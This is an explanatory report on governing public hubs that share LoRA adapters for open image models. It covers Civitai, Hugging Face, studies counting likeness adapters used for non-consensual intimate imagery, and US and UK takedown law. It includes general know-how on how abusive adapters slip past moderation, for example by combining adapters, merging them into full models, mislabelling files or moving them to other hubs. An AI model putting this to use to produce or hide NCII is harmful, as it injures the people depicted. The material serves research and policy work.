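# Governing the public sharing of adapters for open image and language models

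## What adapters are and how the sites that share them work

An adapter is a small file of numbers that changes what a larger AI model produces. The larger model, called the base model, is a general-purpose image or text generator whose weights anyone can download and modify. People make adapters to teach a base model something it does badly or cannot do at all, such as a painter's style, a cartoon character, a brand of shoe or a particular person's face. They share the files on public websites called hubs. Civitai and Hugging Face are two of the largest. Much of this is ordinary creative and technical work, but people also use adapters to make sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person who did not agree to them. Anyone who runs or regulates a hub has to decide which files it may host and who may use them.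 Those decisions depend on a few technical facts about the files and on how hubs make money.

### Base models and fine-tuning

An image or language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion trains on pictures with added noise and learns to remove the noise. After training, it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits a written prompt.

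*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) separates closed models from open ones. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's website or programming interface, so the developer can monitor and filter every request. With an open model, users can download the weights, run the model on their own computer, alter it, and leave out any filter without the developer knowing. The best-known open image model is Stability AI's Stable Diffusion family, first released in 2022. Black Forest Labs released Flux, another open image model, in August 2024.

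People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who trains a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a second model as large as the first. Each such copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes. Few hobbyists could train a model that way, and a public site could hardly store hundreds of thousands of the results.

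### How LoRA works

The commonest way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft for language models. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Fine-tuning adds some change to each matrix, and that change is itself a matrix of the same size. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change is much simpler than the matrix it modifies. In mathematical terms it has low rank, and two thin matrices multiplied together can stand in for it. The adapted matrix is then

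W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the base model's original matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W' is the matrix the model uses when the adapter is on. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The adapter's maker chooses the rank r, which is a small whole number. The constant α scales the change, and dividing by r means the maker doesn't have to retune other settings after trying a different rank.

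Training leaves W frozen and adjusts only A and B. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. Any change the adapter makes to the model's behavior comes from training on the new examples.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 4,096 × 16 numbers for B and 16 × 4,096 for A, or 131,072 in all, which is 0.8% of the original. In general, a rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix needs r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. Many makers use ranks lower than 16. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8, which would halve the size of the adapter in this example. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on GPT-3 and adapted only two of the kinds of matrix inside it, which reduced the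 file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

On a standard set of language tests, Hu and colleagues' LoRA version of the model RoBERTa base averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained weights, while full fine-tuning of all 125 million averaged 86.4. The gap is too small to make LoRA the better method, but it suggests that training far fewer weights loses little performance. For image models, the evidence comes more from what people choose to use. Hawkins and colleagues found that most of the models made to depict real people were LoRAs.

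(Hu and colleagues kept the word "adapter" for an older technique that inserts extra layers into a model and slows it down. Common usage now covers LoRA files too.)

### What follows for anyone governing the files

Adapters are easy to make. Hawkins and colleagues report that a likeness adapter, which reproduces the appearance of a real person, can be made with as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Many people have 20 photographs of a colleague or a former partner, or can find them on social media. The card is expensive, but shops sell it to gamers, and some sites will train the adapter on their own machines for a fee. A hub therefore cannot rely on technical difficulty to limit how many people make adapters.

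An adapter file of some tens or hundreds of megabytes can be copied between sites in seconds, and deleting it from one site leaves the copies elsewhere in place. After Civitai banned likeness adapters in 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media.

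Combining adapters creates a subtler problem. Because adapters work by addition, a user can apply two to the same base model, and the matrix becomes W plus both changes. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats the mixing of LoRAs as its own research field, which aims to make one model handle many tasks. On an image hub, an adapter for a person's face and one for nudity can each look tolerable alone but produce NCII together, so a moderator who judges one file at a time will miss the problem.

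Merging creates a different problem, because a rule that mentions only adapters would not cover a model with an adapter merged into it. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone can compute the merged weights, W', once and save them. The resulting full-size model includes the adapter's effect and runs at its normal speed without a separate adapter.

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, or a close relative of that model, because the matrices have to match in shape and A and B make sense only as corrections to particular weights. The choices of a handful of base-model developers therefore affect every adapter made for their models, which helps anyone trying to govern adapters. The help is limited because a maker who has kept the 20 images can train a new adapter for the next model.

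### Civitai

Civitai started in 2022 and grew around image generation. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million unique monthly visitors in November 2024. It had raised over $5 million from investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In its review of 2024, Civitai reported that 39.9 million images were published and 4,500 models were removed that year. The removals equaled 1.4% of the models published, which implies roughly 320,000 new models. Models were removed for breaking rules, at the request of people whose likeness was used, or because they were duplicates, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much harmful material the site held.

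On Civitai, uploaders give each model a page with sample images, a description and tags, and visitors search by tag, base model or date. The tags make the site unusually easy to study. Hawkins and colleagues could collect likeness adapters there by requesting everything tagged "Celebrity". *CivitAI*, an entry in Aarhus University's CTPwiki, compares the site to DeviantArt, where artists post portfolios, and Hugging Face to GitHub, where programmers keep code. By November 2026 Civitai's generator also made video, music and 3D objects, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's changelog. The wiki entry's description of Civitai as a place for images only is therefore out of date.

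Civitai differs from other adapter-sharing sites mainly in its economy. Users pay with a virtual currency called Buzz, at 1,000 to the US dollar. They spend it on hosted generation, which makes images on the site's computers without the user downloading a model, and on training adapters in the site's Training Studio. They can also post a bounty, a public request with a reward for the best entry. Of the 4,847 bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 2,936 were requests for a LoRA.

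Buzz comes in colours, which matter for governance because they separate different kinds of money. Civitai's *Blue Buzz Adjustments* explains that Yellow Buzz has real-world value and users can trade it, while Blue Buzz is a reward for activities such as watching advertisements and users cannot cash it out. In October 2025 Civitai added Green Buzz, which people can buy by credit card, for the work-safe side of the site.

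Some of the money goes to the people who make the models. In *Creator Compensation*, which introduced the scheme, Civitai promised 25% of all Buzz spent on the generator to the creators of the models and adapters involved. Under the terms that Civitai (2025) set for its Creator Program, creators need a paid membership and a high enough score for activity on the site to turn Buzz into dollars. From 1 November 2026 earnings from generation no longer count towards what creators can bank for cashing out, although Civitai still pays them in Buzz. Later that month the site began to let users hire creators directly, with the Buzz held in escrow until the customer accepts the work. A hub that pays by use rewards whatever is popular, including likeness or explicit adapters if they are popular, unless its rules exclude them. Civitai can also discourage a category by cutting what its creators earn,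 without deleting anything.

Civitai's generator has room for a limited number of models, and the site has auctioned the places. Users bid Buzz each week for the 200 base-model versions that the generator would load, and each day for LoRAs and other extras. The auctions don't affect downloads, so anyone with a suitable computer can still download and run a model that drops out of the generator.

Civitai now runs two sites. Its generator blocks adult content on civitai.com and allows it on civitai.red. According to *Civitai alternative*, a sales page from its rival Sogni and so a source to treat with care, the adult site has accepted only cryptocurrency since the split in 2026. A model can have a separate title, description and cover image on each site, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content, but the model file is the same on both.

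### Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face is a general repository that three French entrepreneurs founded in New York in 2016 (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). By September 2026 its 18 million users were sharing more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Image generators are a small share of the models. Hawkins and colleagues found that around the start of 2025, a little over 50,000 of the site's 1.2 million models turned text into images.

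Each model on Hugging Face has a page with its files and any description the uploader has written. The site also hosts Spaces, small web applications that let visitors run a model in the browser, so like Civitai it offers generation as well as files. Hugging Face's menu lists subscriptions, enterprise plans and paid services for running models, and its income comes from developers and companies. It has no equivalent of Buzz or bounties, and a popular likeness adapter earns its uploader nothing on the site. Such adapters are harder for moderators and researchers to find than on Civitai, because the site is so broad and uploaders label these files less consistently.

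Hugging Face may soon change owners. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. The purchase has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still aimed to close in the first half of 2027 and that regulators had yet to clear the sale. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI".

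Nvidia has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. These promises concern competition, and the announcement includes little about moderation beyond a statement that Nvidia can help improve the platform's safety, among other things. An analyst in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* expects Nvidia to see early which models and datasets are becoming popular, which is information a regulator might also want, for other reasons.

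### Where control is possible

Several parties can intervene between the training of a base model and the appearance of a harmful image, and each knows different things about what is happening.

| Who | What they can act on | What is beyond their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Training data, licence terms, the decision to release the weights | Most of what users do after download |
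| Adapter maker | Choice of training images, consent of the people in them, where to share the file | What others do with the file |
| Hub | Uploads, tags, search results, downloads, creators' pay | Copies on other sites and on private computers |
| Hosted generator | Each prompt, each output, which adapters run together | Images that users make on their own machines |
| Payment company | The hub's ability to take cards | Individual files, and sharing that costs nothing |
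| Site where images appear | The finished image and the account that posted it | The adapter behind the image |

One company can have several of these roles. Civitai is a hub, a hosted generator and a training service, and it also shows finished images in its galleries.

A site's operator can see the most through its hosted generator, because only there do the prompt, the adapters and the picture come together before anyone else sees the result. When Civitai's system detected a mature theme, it automatically added to the prompt a small file that steers the model away from depicting children, as 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes. Users could not switch this safeguard off, but someone who had downloaded the same models could leave it out.

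Payment companies see the least of what is shared, but they have had some of the largest effects. Civitai lost its card processor and stopped taking card payments on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai banned likeness adapters at around the same time, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Card payments later returned with Green Buzz, which can be used only for work-safe content. A processor can threaten a hub's whole income, but it cannot pick out the harmful files, and it acts in its own commercial interests.

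Base-model developers have less control over how their models are used than the top row of the table might suggest. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that the developer of an open model can completely prevent its use for deepfakes, because fine-tuning is so effective. A licence can still have some effect if a hub chooses to apply it. In its generator, Civitai marks base models whose licences prohibit mature content as limited to work-safe content. It also asks people who train adapters on one model, MiniMax H3, to confirm that they had the right to train and share them.

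### Lawful uses

All of these controls also affect people who are doing nothing wrong. The bounties sorted by Ghosh and colleagues suggest that such people want fictional characters, artistic styles, scenery, clothing, mascots, logos and T-shirt designs. In 2,752 of the 4,847 requests, no example image was rated above revealing clothing or light violence, though the text of some still asked for adult material or real people. Hawkins and colleagues list architecture, animation, education and advertising for online shops among the uses of image generators. Adapters suit this kind of work because they keep a product or character looking the same across images.

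People may still object to an adapter made for a lawful purpose. An adapter for a cartoon character may infringe copyright, and one that copies a living painter's style may anger the painter without breaking any law. But an adapter of a real person is not always an abuse, since an actor may want one of their own face.

Research depends on the same technique. Hu and colleagues adapted language models to summarise conversations and to turn plain questions into database queries, and *Customising General Large Language Models for Specialised Emotion Recognition Tasks* (2023) applied LoRA to recognising emotions. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) treats the growing public collections themselves, on Civitai and Hugging Face, as a resource for adapting models to new tasks faster. Accessibility is another plausible use, though there is less evidence for it. For instance, an adapter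 could restrict a model to the plain, uniform symbols that people who cannot speak use on communication boards.

Removing adapters that depict named people would affect almost none of this work. A limit on combining adapters would affect much more of it, because a shop that wants a picture of its own shoe in a watercolour style needs two adapters at once.

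## Counting likeness adapters and the requests for them

In January 2025, about 15% of the adapters on Civitai were likeness adapters. A hub needs a figure like this before it writes a rule so that it can later tell whether the rule had any effect. Outside researchers calculated this one from the site's public records of files, download counts and paid requests. They couldn't see the sexual images that people made on their own computers, so adapter counts measure the harm only indirectly.

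### Counting by the site's own labels

*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of abusive material on the site. It used 87,000 models and 2 million images to examine the themes of the abusive material, the prompts behind it and how other users responded. People who made abusive material often became more prominent on Civitai, which suggests that the community was rewarding them.

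Hawkins and colleagues counted likeness models by the "Celebrity" tag that uploaders had given them. They found 34,439, which the paper's headline figure rounds to almost 35,000. These models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. An early check showed that nearly all of them were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, and they usually had the person's name in the title. Four-fifths were also tagged "LoRA".

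Uploads grew steadily and then jumped in August 2024, when Flux was released. By December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month. The timing suggests that a better base model attracted people who make likeness adapters, but upload counts can't separate that effect from the site's overall growth.

Tags are a much poorer guide to sexual purpose. Of the 34,439 models, 4,998 had the tag "sexy" and 2,975 had "pornstar", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people at the time, so uploaders had good reason to leave off the last two. Searching the descriptions for sexual words produces false positives instead. The word "porn" appeared 765 times in them, and some uploaders mentioned pornography to tell users not to make any.

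Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected records from the whole site instead of a single tag. Their data cover 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models as of 19 January 2025. Of the models, 9,948 were full models and 221,304 were adapters. Each model's record has a field showing whether it depicts a "person of interest", and 33,804 of the adapters were marked as doing so, which is the source of the 15% figure (15.27% before rounding).

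Collecting everything makes it possible to calculate what percentage of a site's models are likenesses. A total of 34,439 likeness models could mean that a site has a serious problem or only that it is very large, and the total will rise as the site grows even if nothing else changes. A hub can instead track the percentage from year to year.

The 40 million images are less useful for this purpose than their number suggests. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share rated above "safe for all ages" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, but that share includes images of invented characters as well as real people. Civitai also banned explicit images of real people from its galleries, so anyone who made them had to keep or post them elsewhere. The ratings are also imperfect. Civitai assigned them using automated classifiers and some human review, and Wagner and Cetinic cite an audit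 in which similar classifiers wrongly marked pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men.

### Labelling a sample by hand

Hugging Face had no equivalent of the "Celebrity" tag, so Hawkins and colleagues had to read model pages to compare the two hubs. They searched both sites for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. They dropped base models, compressed copies of them, and models with fewer than 10 downloads a month on Hugging Face or 250 in total on Civitai. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs. That left 15,349 models, 10,191 from Civitai and 5,158 from Hugging Face.

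They then judged each model from its name and description. It counted as a likeness model if either one mentioned a real person or implied one through a role, as "Walter White" implies the actor Bryan Cranston. For models of screen characters, they also checked the sample images and excluded models whose images were all cartoons. About 2,080 of the 15,349 models were likeness models. About 1,880 of these were on Civitai (18% of the sample there) and 197 were on Hugging Face (just under 4%).

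Judging by their names, 96% of the likeness models depicted women. Labelling the models by hand was useful because only a fifth of Civitai's "Celebrity" models had a "female" or "male" tag. Downloads were slightly more skewed, with models of women receiving 98.4% of the Civitai downloads in this sample.

The sample also supports the suspicion about Flux. On Civitai, 35% of the Flux adapters were likeness adapters, compared with 11% of those for Stable Diffusion. The share was 44% among Flux adapters uploaded in December 2024. These percentages may not hold for the whole site. The search would have missed adapters titled with only a person's name, and makers may have been especially likely to put "Flux" in the title when they already had an older adapter of the same person.

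Few model titles indicated a sexual purpose. Hawkins and colleagues classed about 4% of the whole sample as sexual, a category that included any model of a person who had appeared in pornography. The 130 Flux models in both the sexual and the likeness groups were classed as sexual because of who they depicted. None had a directly sexual term in its name, so a moderator who searched titles for explicit words would have missed them all.

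### Who the adapters depict

To count the different people represented in the 33,804 marked adapters, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the adapters' listings. Uploaders rarely put the person's name in the tags but usually included it in the model's name, along with version numbers, emoji and odd spellings. The researchers cleaned up the model names and ran a standard program that picks out personal names from text.

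Wagner and Cetinic gave each name, with hints from the adapter's tags, to three language models (Mistral Small, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5). Each model had to supply the person's full name, gender, main country and up to three professions, or answer "unknown" if uncertain. Wagner and Cetinic kept an entry only if at least two of the three models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. They removed fictional characters and adapters trained on several people, then merged the entries for each person.

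The result was 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men. Adult performers came second among the women, and public figures came second among the men. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan came up most often.

This procedure is designed to avoid false matches, but it can find only people whom a language model can recognize. An adapter of somebody's classmate would fail at the second step, since all three models should return "unknown". The 8,243 people counted therefore have some public record, and the figure can't be used to estimate what share of the targets were private individuals.

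Hawkins and colleagues found some evidence on that question in the tags. More than 1,100 of the "Celebrity" models also had a tag for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for the streaming site Twitch and 287 for TikTok. At least one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, so an uploader's use of the "Celebrity" tag doesn't prove that the subject is famous.

The most popular models depicted famous people. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 were of women, one was of a man and two were of mixed groups. Forty-six depicted people from film and television, and 25 depicted people from music. These 100 models were 0.3% of the total but had nearly 10% of the downloads. A hub with few moderators could start with the most downloaded models, though this would protect people who already have lawyers and agents.

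### Which of these models broke the rules

A count of likeness models measures violations only if the site forbids such models. Hawkins and colleagues therefore compared their findings with the two hubs' terms of service, which differed in an important way.

Hugging Face's policy prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it. None of the model pages the researchers examined mentioned consent, so they concluded that all the likeness models there probably broke the rule. But in July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. On that reading, a likeness model breaks the rules only when someone uses it for a prohibited purpose.

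Civitai banned showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context" and let people ask for the removal of models of themselves. The ban covered what visitors could see on the site, including the sample images on a model's page, so an uploader who chose modest samples could offer an adapter of an actress and tag it "sexy" without breaking the letter of the rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote the maker of one model of an adult performer, who said it leaned towards explicit pictures because the training images had been explicit. The researchers considered this a gap in the rules. Because of it, even an honest count of violations published by Civitai would have left out most of the 34,439 models.

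Civitai's ban on photorealistic depictions of minors did seem to work, as the researchers found no model designed to produce them. However, people who want such models have strong reasons not to label them, so a study of names and tags is unlikely to find any that exist.

### Paid requests

Civitai's bounties are requests from users, so they show demand that can't be measured by counting what makers chose to upload. Each one has a description, a deadline and usually some example images. Soon after the feature appeared, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. It also found at least one for a private person with no significant presence online.

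Ghosh and colleagues then collected every public bounty posted from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. They saved each page twice, once with mature images blurred, which showed the site's rating of each image, and once unblurred, which gave the images' addresses. They had both versions for 4,847 requests. Of these, 2,984, or 62%, asked for a LoRA (an earlier version of the paper had 2,936), and 1,475 asked for finished images. The preference for LoRAs matters because whoever receives one can make any number of images with it and pass the file on. Most posters got what they wanted, since 84% of the bounties ended with an award.

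The researchers counted a request as mature if at least one example image was rated R or above, because such an image shows what the poster would accept. By this measure, 43% of requests were mature. They then used GPT-4.1 to find remaining requests whose text asked for adult material, which raised the share to 48%. The weekly share rose throughout the period and passed half by September 2024.

"Mature" here mostly means sexual, but Civitai's R rating also covers graphic violence. The share of requests counted as mature also depends on whose labels one uses. When Ghosh and colleagues ran the same images through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged content in 31% of the requests that had images, sometimes for violence. The upward trend is more reliable than any single percentage because Civitai's ratings supplied most of the labels throughout.

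About 7% of all bounties, 323 in total, requested the likeness of a real person. GPT-4.1 picked out 346 candidates, and a person checked each one to reach that count. Women were the target in 289 of these requests and men in 31. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual.

That last number is probably too low. GPT-4.1 refuses to process very explicit images, so for requests with a mature rating the researchers could give it only the title and description. The count could therefore have missed requests that included photographs of a woman but not her name. The other 299 requests may also be harmful, since a user can combine any likeness adapter with one for nudity.

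Four requests were reportedly for a likeness of the poster or the poster's spouse. One of these posters mentioned a wife only after other users questioned the request. Civitai gave the person in the pictures no way to confirm this.

A fairly small group of people posted most of the requests. The most active fifth of those who asked for real people made 56% of such requests. The equivalent share was 53% for non-mature requests in general and 49% for mature ones. These differences are slight (three percentage points of 323 requests is about ten), so they are weak evidence that people who ask for likenesses behave differently from other customers.

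The supply of likeness models looks more lopsided. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. Half the accounts had uploaded only one model each, so the other half had uploaded 96% of the models. A hub that monitored its busiest uploaders would therefore cover most new likeness models, at least until those uploaders spread their work over more accounts.

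Mature bounties paid $6.00 on average and other bounties $5.30, for a total of about $27,000 over the whole period. The true amount was higher, because some posters said in the comments that they had also paid people outside the system. Hawkins and colleagues put tips for likeness models at almost 1.5 million Buzz, or around $1,500. These sums could hardly support many makers, and prominence on the site may have been a stronger motive than money.

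Civitai had a notice for requests involving a real person. It told users that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were acceptable, and it gave the person depicted a way to ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues checked all 323 request pages for the notice. It appeared on 85.6% of the non-sexual requests (all but 43) but only 58.3% of the sexual ones (all but ten), where it was most needed. The gap is worth a hub's attention, but there were only 24 sexual requests, so a difference of a few pages would have changed the second percentage a good deal.

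In August 2024 Civitai went further and banned all bounties for likenesses of real people. Users kept posting requests, and both sexual and non-sexual ones were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Limits of counting from public records

All these counts depend on what uploaders and posters chose to write. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that moderation on hubs has the same weakness, because moderators rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions, tags and sample images.

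An adapter trained to depict a real person would be missing from all the totals if its maker gave it an invented name and a landscape as its sample image. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* proposes working out from the adapter file itself what its maker trained it to produce.

Some files contain a record of their training. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai and could identify the captioning tool used for about 11,000. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual term in those captions. The training record is better evidence than a tag because the training software usually writes it without the uploader's involvement. It still doesn't prove intent, since many makers caption their pictures with automatic tools whose vocabulary comes from Danbooru, an anime image site with many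 sexual tags.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 adapters on a large hub and found detailed training data for fewer than a quarter. The base model was known for 98% of the adapters, but one common training program saved little more than the base model, the number of training steps and a single trigger word, which a user types to activate the adapter.

Downloads are also a weak measure of harm because a person can download an adapter and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images. Someone who runs it through the site's own generator may not download it. Download counts are not comparable between hubs either, because Civitai reported downloads since upload and Hugging Face reported only those from the past month. A record of users' prompts, such as the one that the non-profit AI Forensics studied, is better evidence of what people try to make.

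Public counts exclude adapters that are shared privately. Hawkins and colleagues expected many makers to keep their models to themselves or share them in closed groups. An adapter of a former partner is more likely to stay in such a group than one of a film star, because strangers have little reason to want it. Public counts therefore overrepresent famous people.

### Counts made after the ban

The Hawkins, Wagner and Ghosh data all end by January 2025, four months before Civitai banned likeness adapters, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether the ban worked.

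Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) made the broadest later count, in *Monet*. They searched eight hubs for image models that their makers openly offered for purposes the hubs restrict. They took 99 search terms from the hubs' policies, about ten for each kind of prohibited content, and used GPT-5 to sort the results based on their model pages. They checked 500 of its decisions by hand and found that 90% were right. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947 models, of which 935 were likeness models.

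Comparing 935 with the earlier 33,804 does not show that 97% of likeness adapters had gone. Likeness adapters usually have a person's name as the title, and a search for policy terms will miss a page that contains only a name. Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound for reasons like this. The total is also inflated in one respect, because they counted every version and every copy on another hub separately, and one of the eight "hubs" is an index of files hosted on other sites.

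For sixteen of the likeness models in their study, the maker named a particular social-media creator and said the model was trained on pictures from that person's own posts.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 41 days of posts, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request and share sexual images. The posts and the guides they linked to led to 4,216 models that were still available. Of these, 1,451 had explicit descriptions, and 864 of those were likeness adapters. The likeness adapters depicted 492 different people, and 98.6% of the adapters were of famous women. So explicit likeness adapters were still in circulation nine months after the ban. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 4chan users briefly mentioned such resources more often in July and August 2025.

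The pictures and videos showed different kinds of people from the adapters. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual items and judged that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. This is probably because a likeness adapter takes about 20 photographs to train, while newer tools can undress or animate a person from a single photograph. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity adapters, was used for 36% of the synthetic scenes of celebrities but only 18% of those of other people.

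If that is right, a hub could remove every likeness adapter and much of the abuse of private people would continue. The 55.8% figure is uncertain, however. The system that recognised celebrities agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images, and it would have classed any minor celebrity it failed to recognise as a private person. Cui and colleagues contrast their figure with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the increase must come from the difference in sources, because, as they note, MrDeepFakes, a site central to the earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets.

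### Why the totals differ

The studies counted different things, and the totals make sense only with the unit and the search method beside them.

| Study | What it counted | Where and when | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, by tag | Models of any type with the tag "Celebrity" | Civitai, to December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Hawkins and colleagues, by hand | Likeness models with a base model's name in the title and enough downloads | Civitai and Hugging Face, around the end of 2024 | about 2,080 |
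| Wagner and Cetinic, by mark | Adapters marked "person of interest" | Civitai, January 2025 | 33,804 |
| Wagner and Cetinic, by name | Different people whom language models recognised | Civitai, January 2025 | 8,243 |
| Wang and colleagues | Versions and copies of likeness models that a keyword search found | Eight hubs, to May 2026 | 935 |
| Cui and colleagues | Explicit likeness adapters that forum users shared | 4chan, early 2026 | 864 |

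The two largest totals differ by only 635, which suggests the rough scale is right, though they may agree partly by luck. The "Celebrity" tag covered full models as well as adapters, while Wagner and Cetinic counted only adapters, and neither study compared its list with the other's. Some adapters probably had only the tag and others only the mark. If so, Civitai had more likeness models than either total shows.

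A broad keyword search can inflate a count. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched a list of suggestive terms. The list included "realistic" and "girl", which appear on many ordinary pages, and the paper cautions that a match doesn't confirm what a model is for. The figure measures something different from the two large totals, so its closeness to them is a coincidence.

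To learn what the ban achieved, someone would have to repeat one of the early counts using the same method. This would take little work because Hawkins et al. and Ghosh et al. have both published their code, but the new count would miss adapters from uploaders who know about the ban and now avoid the old tags. The hub could measure the ban's effect more accurately, because it can open the files and see what it has removed.

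### Figures a hub should publish

Civitai has released moderation figures before. Thorn's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024), by a child-protection non-profit, assessed the site and another company against a set of safety principles. Hawkins and colleagues quote an update in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. Those numbers show activity. They don't show how much got through, and for likeness adapters a hub could report more:

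- **The number of likeness adapters on the site on a fixed date, and their share of all adapters.** The hub should state its definition, report full models separately, and give the number of different people as well as the number of files.
- **The result of a random check.** Staff would examine adapters drawn at random, whatever their tags. With 1,000 of them, a true share of 15% would come out within about two percentage points. After a ban the share should be far lower, and a sample of 10,000 or more would be necessary to measure it.
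- **Removals each month, by how the hub found the file.** For each group it should add how long the files had been up and how many downloads they had by then.
- **Requests from people who want a likeness taken down.** The useful numbers are how many arrived, how many the hub granted and how long it took, with private individuals counted apart from public figures.
- **Bounties for real people.** A hub that runs such a system should report how many it refused, and how many it missed and later found, including any that had already paid out.
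- **The number of accounts behind the removed files, and how many of them had broken the rule before.**

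## What the law asks of a site that hosts adapters

Most laws on sexual deepfakes grew out of laws on leaked photographs, so they deal with images and the people who make or share them. But a hub mainly holds files of weights. Whether it can comply by deleting a sample picture, or must also remove the adapter, depends on whether the rule covers the image, the person who makes it, the running system that produces it, or the file. Rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom cover different things, and only British criminal law clearly covers the file of an undressing adapter.

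### Rules about images

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 lets people demand the removal of intimate images of themselves, including generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. A "covered platform" that receives a valid request has 48 hours to take down the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026).

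The Take It Down Act covers a platform if it serves the public and mainly provides a forum for content that users supply. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* lists social media, messaging, gaming, and image and video sharing among the services the FTC has in mind. Civitai, with its public galleries, easily meets this definition. Whether Hugging Face does is less certain, because the Act's examples of user content include images, audio and games but not models. But the list is open-ended and users supply nearly everything on the site, so Hugging Face would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

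The duty to remove intimate images doesn't extend to adapters. If the sample picture on an adapter's page is an intimate image of a real woman, the hub must remove the picture within two days of her request, but it can leave the adapter up. Anyone who downloads the adapter can make new pictures of her. Because these aren't identical copies of the old one, she would have to find each new picture and report it to whichever site was showing it.

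A valid request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The FTC (2026) recommends giving each request a reference number and updating the person on its progress. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, so a hub that ignored a hundred requests would risk about $5.3 million if each one counted as a violation.

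Britain has been adding a similar duty to its Online Safety Act. In April 2026 a minister asked the House of Lords to accept an amendment requiring services to have systems for taking down reported intimate images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* gives the deadline as 48 hours. In September the regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

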